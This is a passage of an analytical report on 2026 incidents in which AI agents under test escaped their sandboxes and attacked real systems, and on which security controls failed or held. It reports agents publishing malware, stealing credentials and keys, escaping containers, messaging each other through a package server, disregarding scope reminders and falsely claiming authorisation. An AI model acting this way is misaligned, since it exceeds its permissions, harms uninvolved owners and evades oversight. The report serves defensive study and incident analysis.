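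The models read the evidence as real less often during their runs than fresh instances did. Anthropic showed each output from the PyPI run to fresh instances of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. They answered "real" for 79 per cent of the outputs, but during the run the model clearly read the evidence that way in only 1 per cent of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent, counting only the period when it was debating the question.

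The agents had been told that they had no internet access, which justifies a lower final probability that they were on the real internet. It doesn't justify treating a genuine certificate as evidence of a fake one, because a strong starting belief can outweigh a clue but shouldn't change which conclusion the clue supports. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the original agent and the fresh instances, because the fresh instances had to answer a direct question that the original agent often didn't address.

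In one follow-up test, Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5 per cent. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the 5 a "lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. The question contained no information about the target, so it was not evidence for a lower estimate.

The agent's high initial belief that it was in a simulation is easier to understand. Models do much of their training in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline them to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. The false prompt strengthened that belief. An agent that believes "you do not have internet access" will treat everything it reaches as simulated, whereas the instruction "do not access the internet" would still apply if the network turned out to be open.

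### Why a 1 per cent chance is too high

Better estimates would not have been enough. An agent also has to weigh what happens if it is wrong, and the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the target is real and belongs to someone who has not agreed to the attack. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 unit if the target is part of the exercise, and does 1,000 units of harm if it isn't. The expected value of going ahead is then

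(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000.

At p = 1 per cent, this is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so the agent should stop even though it is 99 per cent likely to be right. The break-even probability is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. It would be about 1 per cent if the harm were 100 times the gain, and about 9 per cent if the harm were ten times the gain.

By this standard, Mythos 5's reasoning fails even if it reported its estimates honestly. It put the chance of a real target at 5 per cent and then at 1 to 2 per cent, both well above 0.1 per cent. The same argument applies to Opus 4.7 with a smaller ratio of harm to gain. When Anthropic asked it what the company's system was, it gave an average probability of 25 per cent that the system belonged to a real company unconnected with the exercise. At that probability, going ahead makes sense only if the harm is less than about three times the gain, and the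 harm of deleting a stranger's account is presumably greater than that when the gain is winning a practice exercise.

The ratio of 1,000 is invented. An agent should apply the rule to each action separately, because it can hardly ever be 99.9 per cent sure of its surroundings and would never finish an exercise if every action required that. Reading a public web page does almost no harm even if the site is real, so the agent can do it while quite uncertain. It needs much stronger grounds to publish malware. It can also look for more evidence, or ask someone if anyone is available to answer. If the task names a machine and permits an attack on it, the owner has accepted the risk and p is close to zero even if the machine is real. An agent with a clear scope therefore seldom has to work out whether its surroundings are real.

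### What changed the agents' behaviour

Anthropic tested what influences these models, since they do not necessarily calculate expected values. It chose a point in each agent's transcript, changed something in the text before that point, restarted the agent from there, and counted how often it carried on. The replays began at different points, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

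| Agent | Change to the transcript | Carried on without the change | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system is real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, just before the action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | 69% | 67% |
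| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | A line in its own reasoning saying that the target is real | 94.5% | 0% |

The top row shows the difference between belief and action most clearly. With the added signs, Mythos 5 said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it carried on just as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

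Opus 4.7 responded instead to whether it had permission. Proof that the company was real didn't change its behaviour, which makes sense because it already believed this. A banner forbidding access cut its activity by two-thirds, and most of the remaining activity was reading. It had apparently never considered by itself whether it had permission. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75 per cent of cases, but when asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had.

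Replays suggest that the research model stopped unprompted in July more by luck than by good judgement, although stopping made it look the most responsible of the three models. When it was restarted from the point where it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It was much more willing to stop if it had a legitimate way out. When Anthropic added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

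A reminder of the scope was much less effective after only three turns of Mythos 5's own work, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect. The October follow-up on the GitHub attack found the same pattern. According to Infobae, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, but in 13 per cent when researchers had edited its notes beforehand to warn of harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent with explicit evidence that the developers were real.

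Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a bleaker finding from AISI's investigation: the model kept attempting attacks even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people unconnected with the test. When asked, it often acknowledged the harm and continued. The two findings may differ because of when the warning came, or because one warning appeared in the model's own notes. A company that discovers such an agent halfway through an attack shouldn't count on persuading it to stop.

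Each replay starts partway through a run, so an agent that had already done harm by then may partly have been continuing its own pattern. In the longer replays, another AI model simulated the responses. These limits make the results better evidence of what affects the agent's behaviour than of how often such attacks would happen.

### A fault in the test or in the model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the model). It said its models had been told something false and had believed it, "arguably reasonably". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic withdrew the original judgement in the September assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong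 claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

AISI puts more weight on how the agents pursued their task. It says nobody instructed the agent to deceive and that deception "emerged as a by-product". It is more cautious about what the agent believed, because the evidence on whether it knew it was dealing with real people was mixed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a label that suits an agent that carries out a request but ignores what the person wanted.

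Other critics think the models' beliefs don't matter. Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. BTW Media argues that Anthropic should judge its repaired tests by whether the controls keep an agent away from unauthorised systems, whatever the agent infers about those systems. This is clearly right for containment. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

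An open network made these incidents possible, but what happened next depended heavily on the model, even under the same conditions. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent.

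Part of the difference probably comes from Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5, which it now calls a mistake. One version practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The other skipped those tasks and scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Its tests of newer models are hard to interpret because those models did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation.

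The September assessment is still a company's judgement of its own products. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Until METR publishes its findings, outsiders can check only the PyPI transcript, which Anthropic has released. METR might also help settle whether Mythos 5 ever truly believed it was in a simulation. Tools that read the model's internal activity gave weak hints of doubts it didn't write down, but those tools sometimes report things that aren't there.

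Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, but its own tests leave some room for doubt. The tests simulated software, data and infrastructure work, with tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or crossing the edge of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, though the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. Ordinary firms create the same ambiguity whenever they keep a practice copy of a live system. A developer at the booking firm might tell an agent that it is working on the test database and can delete whatever it likes, then give it a token that also opens the live one.

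## Which preventive controls fail and which hold

Preventive controls stop a harmful action before it happens, for example by blocking a connection or refusing a request. Each rests on an assumption about the system around it. A developer might give an agent a token for the test database, assuming it opens nothing else, when it also opens the live one. In 2026, agents broke several assumptions behind preventive controls. Often the control worked as intended, but the agent got past it through a service that nobody had treated as part of the boundary.

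### Network limits and the package server

On 9 July, OpenAI's egress controls blocked an agent's direct connection, but the agent got out through the package server. OpenAI had installed this server partly as a safety measure, so that containers wouldn't contact public package registries themselves. The design relied on the server only fetching packages.

Patching made that assumption true again for less than two days. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, an agent succeeded by using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about.

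OpenAI has since removed the server from this environment. It now blocks high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and limits their connections at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. It has also added controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials had created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which could have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

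A list of approved destinations has a similar weakness if any of them forwards requests to other sites. The July agents used public web-testing and screenshot services as relays. On Hugging Face's workers, they fetched their instructions from a dataset on Hugging Face. A filter on those workers would presumably have had to allow connections to the company's own site.

The booking firm could avoid much of this by having a separate machine copy approved packages into an internal store with no route to the internet, so an agent that took over the store could not get out through it. Developers would have to wait for new packages, which is probably why many firms prefer a server that fetches them on demand.

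### Shared and long-lived credentials

OpenAI gave many research workloads the same credential for the package server. Sharing it is safe only if the credential can do nothing but install packages and every holder is equally trustworthy. In May, agents used it to leave each other notes, without needing an exploit. On 26 June, other agents exploited a flaw in how the server renewed credentials to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential.

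OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads during the rebuild. But on 9 July agents obtained anonymous access tokens from the server. These tokens were valid for a year, far longer than any agent run needs. The agents tried to use them to gain administrator access but failed.

The signing key that agents stole on 13 July did more damage. Anyone who held it could make new administrator credentials, so deleting a rogue account would not have helped while the key stayed valid. According to OpenAI, the key still worked on 19 July. Agents running on a different model found it among files that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that required no login. If OpenAI had replaced the key every day, those agents would have had to break in again, even with the theft still undetected.

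The usual fix is to give each run its own credential, which is limited to the run's task and expires when the run ends. But expiry helps mainly once an agent has lost its access to the system. The cloud credentials on Hugging Face's workers were temporary, and the agents' control program collected current ones from each worker it started on. Replacing stolen credentials works better once the intruder is out. When OpenAI found copies of stolen credentials in the agents' storage account, Hugging Face had already replaced at least two of them.

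### Containers

All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent can therefore escape its container if the kernel has a flaw it can exploit, or if someone has given the container control over the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent inside one has less to attack.

In July, agents got past containers both with and without a kernel exploit. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents noticed that the kernel under their container had a recently published vulnerability. They retrieved an exploit, adapted it, gained root access to the machine and moved from there to others. At Hugging Face, agents reached the host machine by using the permissions available from a compromised worker.

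The evidence on virtual machines is more encouraging but thin. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine in which their sandbox ran. OpenAI doesn't report that either broke out of it, and one next tried the network instead. The company now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

Anthropic has also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and uses its own models to attack them and find weaknesses. In a review of recent internal evaluations, it found that models had exploited misconfigured sandboxes, but it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. The review was an automated search of the company's own records, so it is mild evidence at best. A virtual machine also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a vulnerable service it can reach over the network,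 which is how the agent of 9 July got out.

### Package names and registries

When a build script installs a package by name, the firm assumes the name refers to the package its developers intended. Mythos 5 exploited this assumption by registering an unclaimed name, which required no flaw in PyPI.

One of OpenAI's agents exploited the package server's cache to store its own container image (a packaged program, ready to run) under a name already used by a trusted benchmark image. A machine that requested the trusted image could then have run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did, but it doesn't identify a control that would have prevented it.

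The security vendor whose credentials leaked to Mythos 5 seems to have made a different mistake. Anthropic believes the vendor's scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install. The scanner ran the malicious package where it could read the company's credentials, even though such scanners exist to run code that may be malicious.

A firm can protect an established name by recording the package's cryptographic fingerprint and refusing anything that doesn't match. This would catch a substituted image, but not a package that was malicious from its first version, as can happen when an attacker registers an unclaimed name. To prevent that, the firm can register its internal names itself or wait before installing anything new. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, so a firm with a one-day delay would never have received it. Someone would have to decide which security updates are urgent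 enough to skip the delay.

### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction can only work if the model still gives it weight when it acts. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of Anthropic's replays, but this fell to 55 per cent with just one turn between the reminder and the harmful action.

Instructions are still worth writing because they take little effort, and the prompts in Anthropic's incidents had set no scope. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, and to confirm beforehand that the task has a solution. Repeating the scope before each risky action might preserve more of the instructions' effect. However, Anthropic tested only single reminders, and a reminder might have less effect after fifty repetitions.

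Even in the best case, one replay in ten continued. If the booking firm can't accept that an agent will occasionally delete the live database, it has to take away the agent's permission to do so.

### A supplier's assurance

From April, months before the July disclosures, Anthropic hardened its own infrastructure by blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, reducing the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of an environment that another company had built.

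The arrangement assumed that if one company believed the environment was sealed, somebody had checked. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection.

AISI's incident involved a different misunderstanding, because AISI had provided internet access on purpose. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations of how the tests would run. The source is anonymous and the only one cited for this claim, but the account fits AISI's admission that it had not told the agents to leave the public internet alone.

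Anthropic now requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. At OpenAI, a tester who only tried to open a web page from inside a container would have seen the connection fail and might have wrongly concluded that the environment was sealed. The test has to cover every service the agent can reach, and everything those services can reach in turn.

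### What held or limited the damage

Narrow permissions stopped one of the agents at Hugging Face. After the GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a worker, it obtained credentials that let it read information about that machine and its own workload. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's system denied the agent's requests for wider listings of the cluster and for stored secrets. Other agents reached administrator level from the same kind of worker by using a service account with broader rights. Least privilege worked where Hugging Face had applied it, but one credential with overly broad rights was enough to give the other agents administrator access.

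PyPI's defences slowed Mythos 5 down before they removed its package. The agent began looking for an email account at about its 85th action and published the package at about its 1,400th, out of 1,881. In Anthropic's timeline, the search for an email address, a phone number and money takes up a large part of that gap. A human attacker might well have given up or paid for a phone number. An agent that doesn't get bored can keep trying ways past the same obstacles, so barriers of this kind delay an attack but give little certainty of stopping it.

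The package was removed automatically. Fast removal is less useful against malware that does its damage on installation, but it would still have protected most ordinary users, since apparently only security vendors installed the package that quickly.

The open-source maintainer in AISI's test blocked a malicious change, partly because of how the project was structured. The agent could propose a change and create as many supporters as it liked, but it couldn't approve the change itself.

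Human approval protects only the steps that come after it. Nobody merged the agents' draft pull request at Hugging Face, but it still triggered the automated build, which ran their code and made a network connection for them. The booking firm should therefore check what its build service does with a change before anyone approves it, and which credentials the service can use at that point.

### Safeguards around the model

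In the tests that went wrong, OpenAI and Anthropic left out most of the safeguards in their commercial products, such as cyber classifiers and automated review of risky actions.

OpenAI reports that out-of-scope compromises on ExploitGym dropped more than a hundredfold with its production harness and system prompt, compared with the plainer prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer over some of the July runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

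Both results are preliminary and self-reported. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many compromises would remain. If 10 per cent of 20,000 runs compromised something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 runs, any of which could lead to a breach. The test also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it doesn't show which one matters. OpenAI's report attributes the effect to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it's unclear which customers would benefit.

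A replay can show that the reviewer would have objected to an action, but the agent might then have tried something else.

Anthropic ran a similar test on its own incidents, using a feature of its coding product called auto mode, which checks proposed actions and denies dangerous ones. The results are also self-reported, but more detailed. Auto mode would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's behaviour looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode has instructions to permit. Auto mode therefore treated a real target as part of the exercise, much as the agent had.

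In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real target after a denial, whereas Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to go ahead. If denials were independent, three consecutive actions would all be denied about 29 per cent of the time at Mythos 5's denial rate, but only about once in 2,900 times at the research model's. Denials probably come in clusters, so the real figures will differ, but auto mode would alert a user to Mythos 5's behaviour quickly and might never do so for the research model.

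Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three runs near the start, within the first 7,000 tokens. The prompts made detection easier because they openly described an attack, whereas a request to repair the booking firm's build would look innocent. When Anthropic scored the agents' actions without the prompts, the classifiers still flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each run. They would be useless in a real hacking test because they would flag the assigned work along with everything else.

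Training is also a safeguard, and it may still work when a developer switches the others off. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that it could cheat on attacked in 38 per cent of runs. But Mythos 5, one of the eight production models, had behaved very badly in the simulation based on Anthropic's own incidents, so a model's good behaviour in one scenario is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

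A firm can reasonably rely on these safeguards to some extent when it uses a commercial product with all of them switched on, but it should not rely on them at all against an attacker who runs an open-weight model.

### Three layers with a shared part

Firms usually respond to an unreliable control by adding another. Suppose three controls each fail 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they all depend on one component that fails 5 per cent of the time, they fail together at least 5 per cent of the time, or at least 50 times as often.

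More exactly, the chance that all three controls fail is about 5.01 per cent. Each control fails 10 per cent of the time overall, so it must fail for its own reasons in about 5.3 per cent of the cases where the shared component works, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³.

| Arrangement | Chance that every control fails |
|---|---|
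| Three independent controls | 0.1% |
| Three controls that share the component | 5.01% |
| Four controls that share the component | 5.00% |
| Two controls that share it and one that doesn't | 0.53% |

Adding a fourth control of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while moving one of the existing three off the shared component cuts it by a factor of almost ten.

OpenAI's package server was part of the network boundary, separated one run from the next, and supplied the images that machines ran under trusted names. An agent that controlled the server could get past all three protections, even though they would look separate on a diagram. A store of secrets can create the same dependence. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so one theft endangered both prevention and detection.

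Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same mistaken belief. Anthropic stated in its prompts that the models had no internet access, and its network arrangements were supposed to ensure this. Both relied on the same misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so the prompts gave no protection once the network turned out to be open.

Even the 0.1 per cent figure for independent controls is too optimistic for this kind of intruder, because it applies only if controls fail by chance. An agent looks for the conditions under which a control fails and can pass them on to others. In July, agents got past controls one at a time, keeping the token or machine they gained from each, although OpenAI argues that agents facing several independent controls must get past them all simultaneously. Independent controls therefore work best when the firm also replaces keys and rebuilds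 machines on a schedule, so that intruders lose what they have gained.

### Familiar fundamentals or a new architecture

OpenAI writes that agents acting together "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication remain as important as ever. Much of the evidence supports this. The agents used leaked tokens, a published kernel flaw, a stale signing key and worker credentials with too many permissions. Anthropic's models got into real companies through weak passwords and services that required no password. Fixing these ordinary faults would have made a firm much harder to attack.

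The analyst firm Forrester puts more weight on changing the architecture. It recommends that firms map the indirect paths of trust through package servers, code repositories and dataset hosts, isolate their package infrastructure, and design containment on the assumption that a model will attack it. It also wants independent containment tests before anyone runs a highly capable model with reduced safeguards. Forrester has a reason to call for something new because it is promoting its own security framework, but the package server is a good example of the problem. OpenAI took the basic security measures of finding the compromise, rebuilding the server and blocking the known flaws, but agents got through again within two days.

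OpenAI's repairs were also architectural. It removed the server, moved risky code into virtual machines and put a second network barrier around the first. OpenAI could fairly call all of this segmentation, so part of the disagreement is about words. The practical difference is where a firm applies the old principles. Most firms apply them to laptops, user accounts and production servers, but treat package servers and build services as background infrastructure, which an agent with a shell can attack continuously.

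The booking firm should still start with the basics, because its stray cloud credential is more dangerous than an unknown flaw in its package server. Redesign is more urgent for a firm that runs capable agents on its internal network, and most urgent for one that tests them without safeguards.

Firms also need to check whether their controls still work after they change their systems. OpenAI recommends having AI agents continuously try to break the most important controls, since gaps often appear when several harmless changes combine. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells models that would do the testing, but the advice is sound as long as the testing agents don't get the broad, permanent access that caused the trouble.

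### The controls compared

| Control | What it assumes | What happened in 2026 | Repair or remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limits with an internal package server | The server only fetches packages | The direct block held, but agents got out through the server | Give the server no route out, and add a separate network barrier |
| Shared and long-lived credentials | Every holder is trustworthy and nobody steals them | Agents turned a shared credential into an administrator's, and a stolen key worked six days later | Issue one short-lived credential per run and replace signing keys often |
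| Container isolation | No usable kernel flaw and no excess privileges | Agents took over host machines at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Use virtual machines, patch quickly and remove privileges |
| Package names and registries | A name leads to the expected code | Mythos 5 claimed an unused name, and an OpenAI agent replaced a trusted image | Check fingerprints, reserve names and delay new packages |
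| Instructions in a prompt | The model keeps giving them weight | A reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays, but in 55% after one turn | State the scope as an instruction, and enforce it outside the model |
| A supplier's assurance | Somebody has checked | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet was open | Test every direct and indirect route before each evaluation |
| Narrow permissions | No broader credential is within reach | One agent's wider requests failed, while others found a broader credential | Apply the limit to every credential on the machine |
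| Removal by a registry | Few users install a package in its first hour | PyPI removed the package within an hour, after 15 systems had installed it | Wait before installing new packages |
| Approval by a person | The reviewer is alert and nothing runs before approval | A maintainer refused malicious code, but Hugging Face's build ran unapproved code | Restrict what builds can do before approval |
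| Safeguards around the model | They are switched on and recognise the danger | OpenAI reports a reduction of more than 100-fold, and Anthropic's auto mode would have denied 7% to 66% of actions | Seek outside tests, and keep controls that don't depend on the model |

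## Why detection and response come late

When a preventive control fails, someone must notice the intrusion, work out what it means and stop it. OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the package server in May 2026, more than six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. Responders investigated the agents' activity in June and again in early July, but OpenAI was running the evaluation again when the attack began. It connected the agents to the breach only on 20 July, a week after the last action in Hugging Face's log.

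An alert can lead to no action because its data is incomplete, because staff misread the alert, or because nobody is sure who is allowed to halt the work. Better sensors only help with missing data, which was often not the main problem at OpenAI.

### The alerts at OpenAI

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission, so the data was available. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told, but it admits that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A research team might treat a note on a server as an odd test result and not ask, as a security team would, who else could write there.

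On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks which network services will answer it. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The responders seem mainly to have misjudged what the activity meant. Tracing the sweep to a hacking test could have seemed to explain it, since such tests produce traffic that looks like hacking, but the responders still needed to ask whether the agents were inside the test's limits. They may also have lacked data, because OpenAI doesn't say that they knew agents had made themselves administrators of the server the evening before.

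OpenAI discovered the compromise almost nine days after it happened, and only because the agents' heavy use had brought the server down late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. An intruder that used the server less heavily might have stayed longer.

Responders took the server offline the same day. OpenAI's own responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the company says the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not know how significant it was. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, although the agents still had reasons to look for another way out.

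OpenAI's timeline contains no alert from then until 19 July, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. The missing data seems to be the main failure here. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown party. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

The alert that finally led to action, about unusual identity-related calls linked to the package server, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the time in between they spent investigating and how much deciding. It has since promised to clarify who may pause an evaluation and to build tools for halting one across the company, which suggests that both the authority and the tools were inadequate.

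Shutting everything down took much longer. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another copy of a model from that family still running and shut it down on 29 July. The company apparently had no complete list of what was running.

### Hours to spread and hours to contain

OpenAI's event log allows a comparison between the speed of the agents and the speed of the response.

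| What happened | When (UTC) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the first secrets leaked by a Hugging Face worker to their appearance on the agents' board | 11 July, 04:38 to 05:04 | 26 minutes |
| From the first command on a worker to administrative and host-level access in several clusters | From 11 July, 16:07 | Under 13 hours |
| From the first command on a worker to the download of source code | 11 July, 16:07, to 13 July, 00:50 | 32 hours 43 minutes |
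| From OpenAI's alert to the reading of 956 stored secrets | 19 July, 12:03 to 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| From OpenAI's alert to root access on a host machine | 19 July, 12:03 to 15:59 | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| From OpenAI's alert to the first steps to stop the runs | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From OpenAI's alert to the deletion of the agents' newest administrator account | 19 July, 12:03, to 20 July, 00:55 | 12 hours 52 minutes |

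The theft of the secrets and the takeover of the host happened after the alert, so OpenAI could have prevented them without better detection. By the time it acted, ending the runs was not enough. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts, shut down six workloads that agents had created and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

At Hugging Face, no human process could have reacted within the 26 minutes before the first credentials reached other agents. The agents then needed almost eleven and a half hours to get from the first leaked secrets to their first command on a worker. A company that detected the leak and replaced the credentials in that time would have had a reasonable chance of limiting the attack. New credentials alone would not have fixed the template injection that produced the first command, because it was a separate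 flaw.

Suppose one person at the booking firm reads the security alerts at nine each morning. If alerts arrive at random times, the average wait is 12 hours, and 46 per cent of waits (11 hours out of 24) are longer than the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. This optimistically assumes that the firm's systems raise an alert at the first command.

### OpenAI's new target

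OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This default matters more than the speed, because the June run continued when staff saw no need to stop it, and they now need a good reason to let a run continue.

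If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the two half-hours would have ended at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This comparison is a little generous, because the rule covers monitors that read models' reasoning and actions, while the alert came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI also calls the notification time a goal and gives no figures on how often it is met. A system that automatically ends evaluations when nobody answers the page is still in development.

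Before July, OpenAI mostly monitored models that its staff used for coding, not those in research runs. It says its current monitoring system would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

The dates make this plausible. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server about 76 hours before a Hugging Face worker first leaked its secrets, so the monitor could have missed more than two days of activity and the claim would still hold. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built and tuned its reviews with hindsight, and no outside body has published a check of the claim.

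It also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters when a company launches tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of 20,000 harmless runs, staff have 200 false alarms to clear, which takes 100 hours at half an hour each. A team under that pressure may dismiss alarms quickly or weaken the rule about pausing.

Even a perfect monitor would only have alerted the security team. The team that responded on 27 June had a timely warning and correctly identified which evaluation the traffic came from. The claim therefore depends on whether responders now make a different decision when they are alerted.

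### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own systems, before OpenAI told it anything. The company collects telemetry, or records of events such as logins, running programs and network connections. A language model sorts the unusual events into likely signs of an attack and everyday noise. Hugging Face says that the correlation of several signals, rather than any single event, gave the agents away.

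Correlating weak signals helps because signals that are common individually rarely occur together by chance. Suppose three kinds of unusual event each occur on a given machine one day in 100 for innocent reasons. A firm with 1,000 machines would see about 30 such events a day, too many to investigate properly. If the events are independent, all three would occur on the same machine on the same day only about once in 1,000 days across the whole firm. Real events are less independent, since a faulty software update can cause all three at once, but a machine that shows them together still deserves attention first.

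The agents' failed attempts made detection and response harder. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying it had to correlate "thousands of low-signal events" while the agent kept trying new paths, and that the failed attempts hid the successful one. Failed attempts give a defender more chances to notice an attack, but they also make it harder to tell which machines the intruder controls.

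Detection still came late. The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for "roughly two and a half days", according to a passage skybrian copied into *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post on the forum Tildes. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote only that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", which probably means Monday or later. By Monday the agents already had the source code. About two-thirds of the recorded actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, according to daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

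### When commercial models refused to help

The company then had to establish what the intruder had done. It ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours rather than the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands and exploits. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

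Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, so the refusals may have been more of a nuisance than a serious setback. It says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advises firms to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own infrastructure. That suits a company whose business is hosting AI models. The booking firm would do better to find an outside investigator in advance and ask which models the investigator can use. It should also treat a quick reconstruction of the incident as provisional, since Hugging Face later had to correct its own.

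### Victims that noticed nothing

Hugging Face was unusual in finding its intruder. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during tests had noticed nothing, and Anthropic itself was slow to find the incidents. AISI responded fastest of the group, stopping its runs within about an hour. That hour presumably began when somebody noticed the problem, because its agents' unsanctioned actions were spread over four days.

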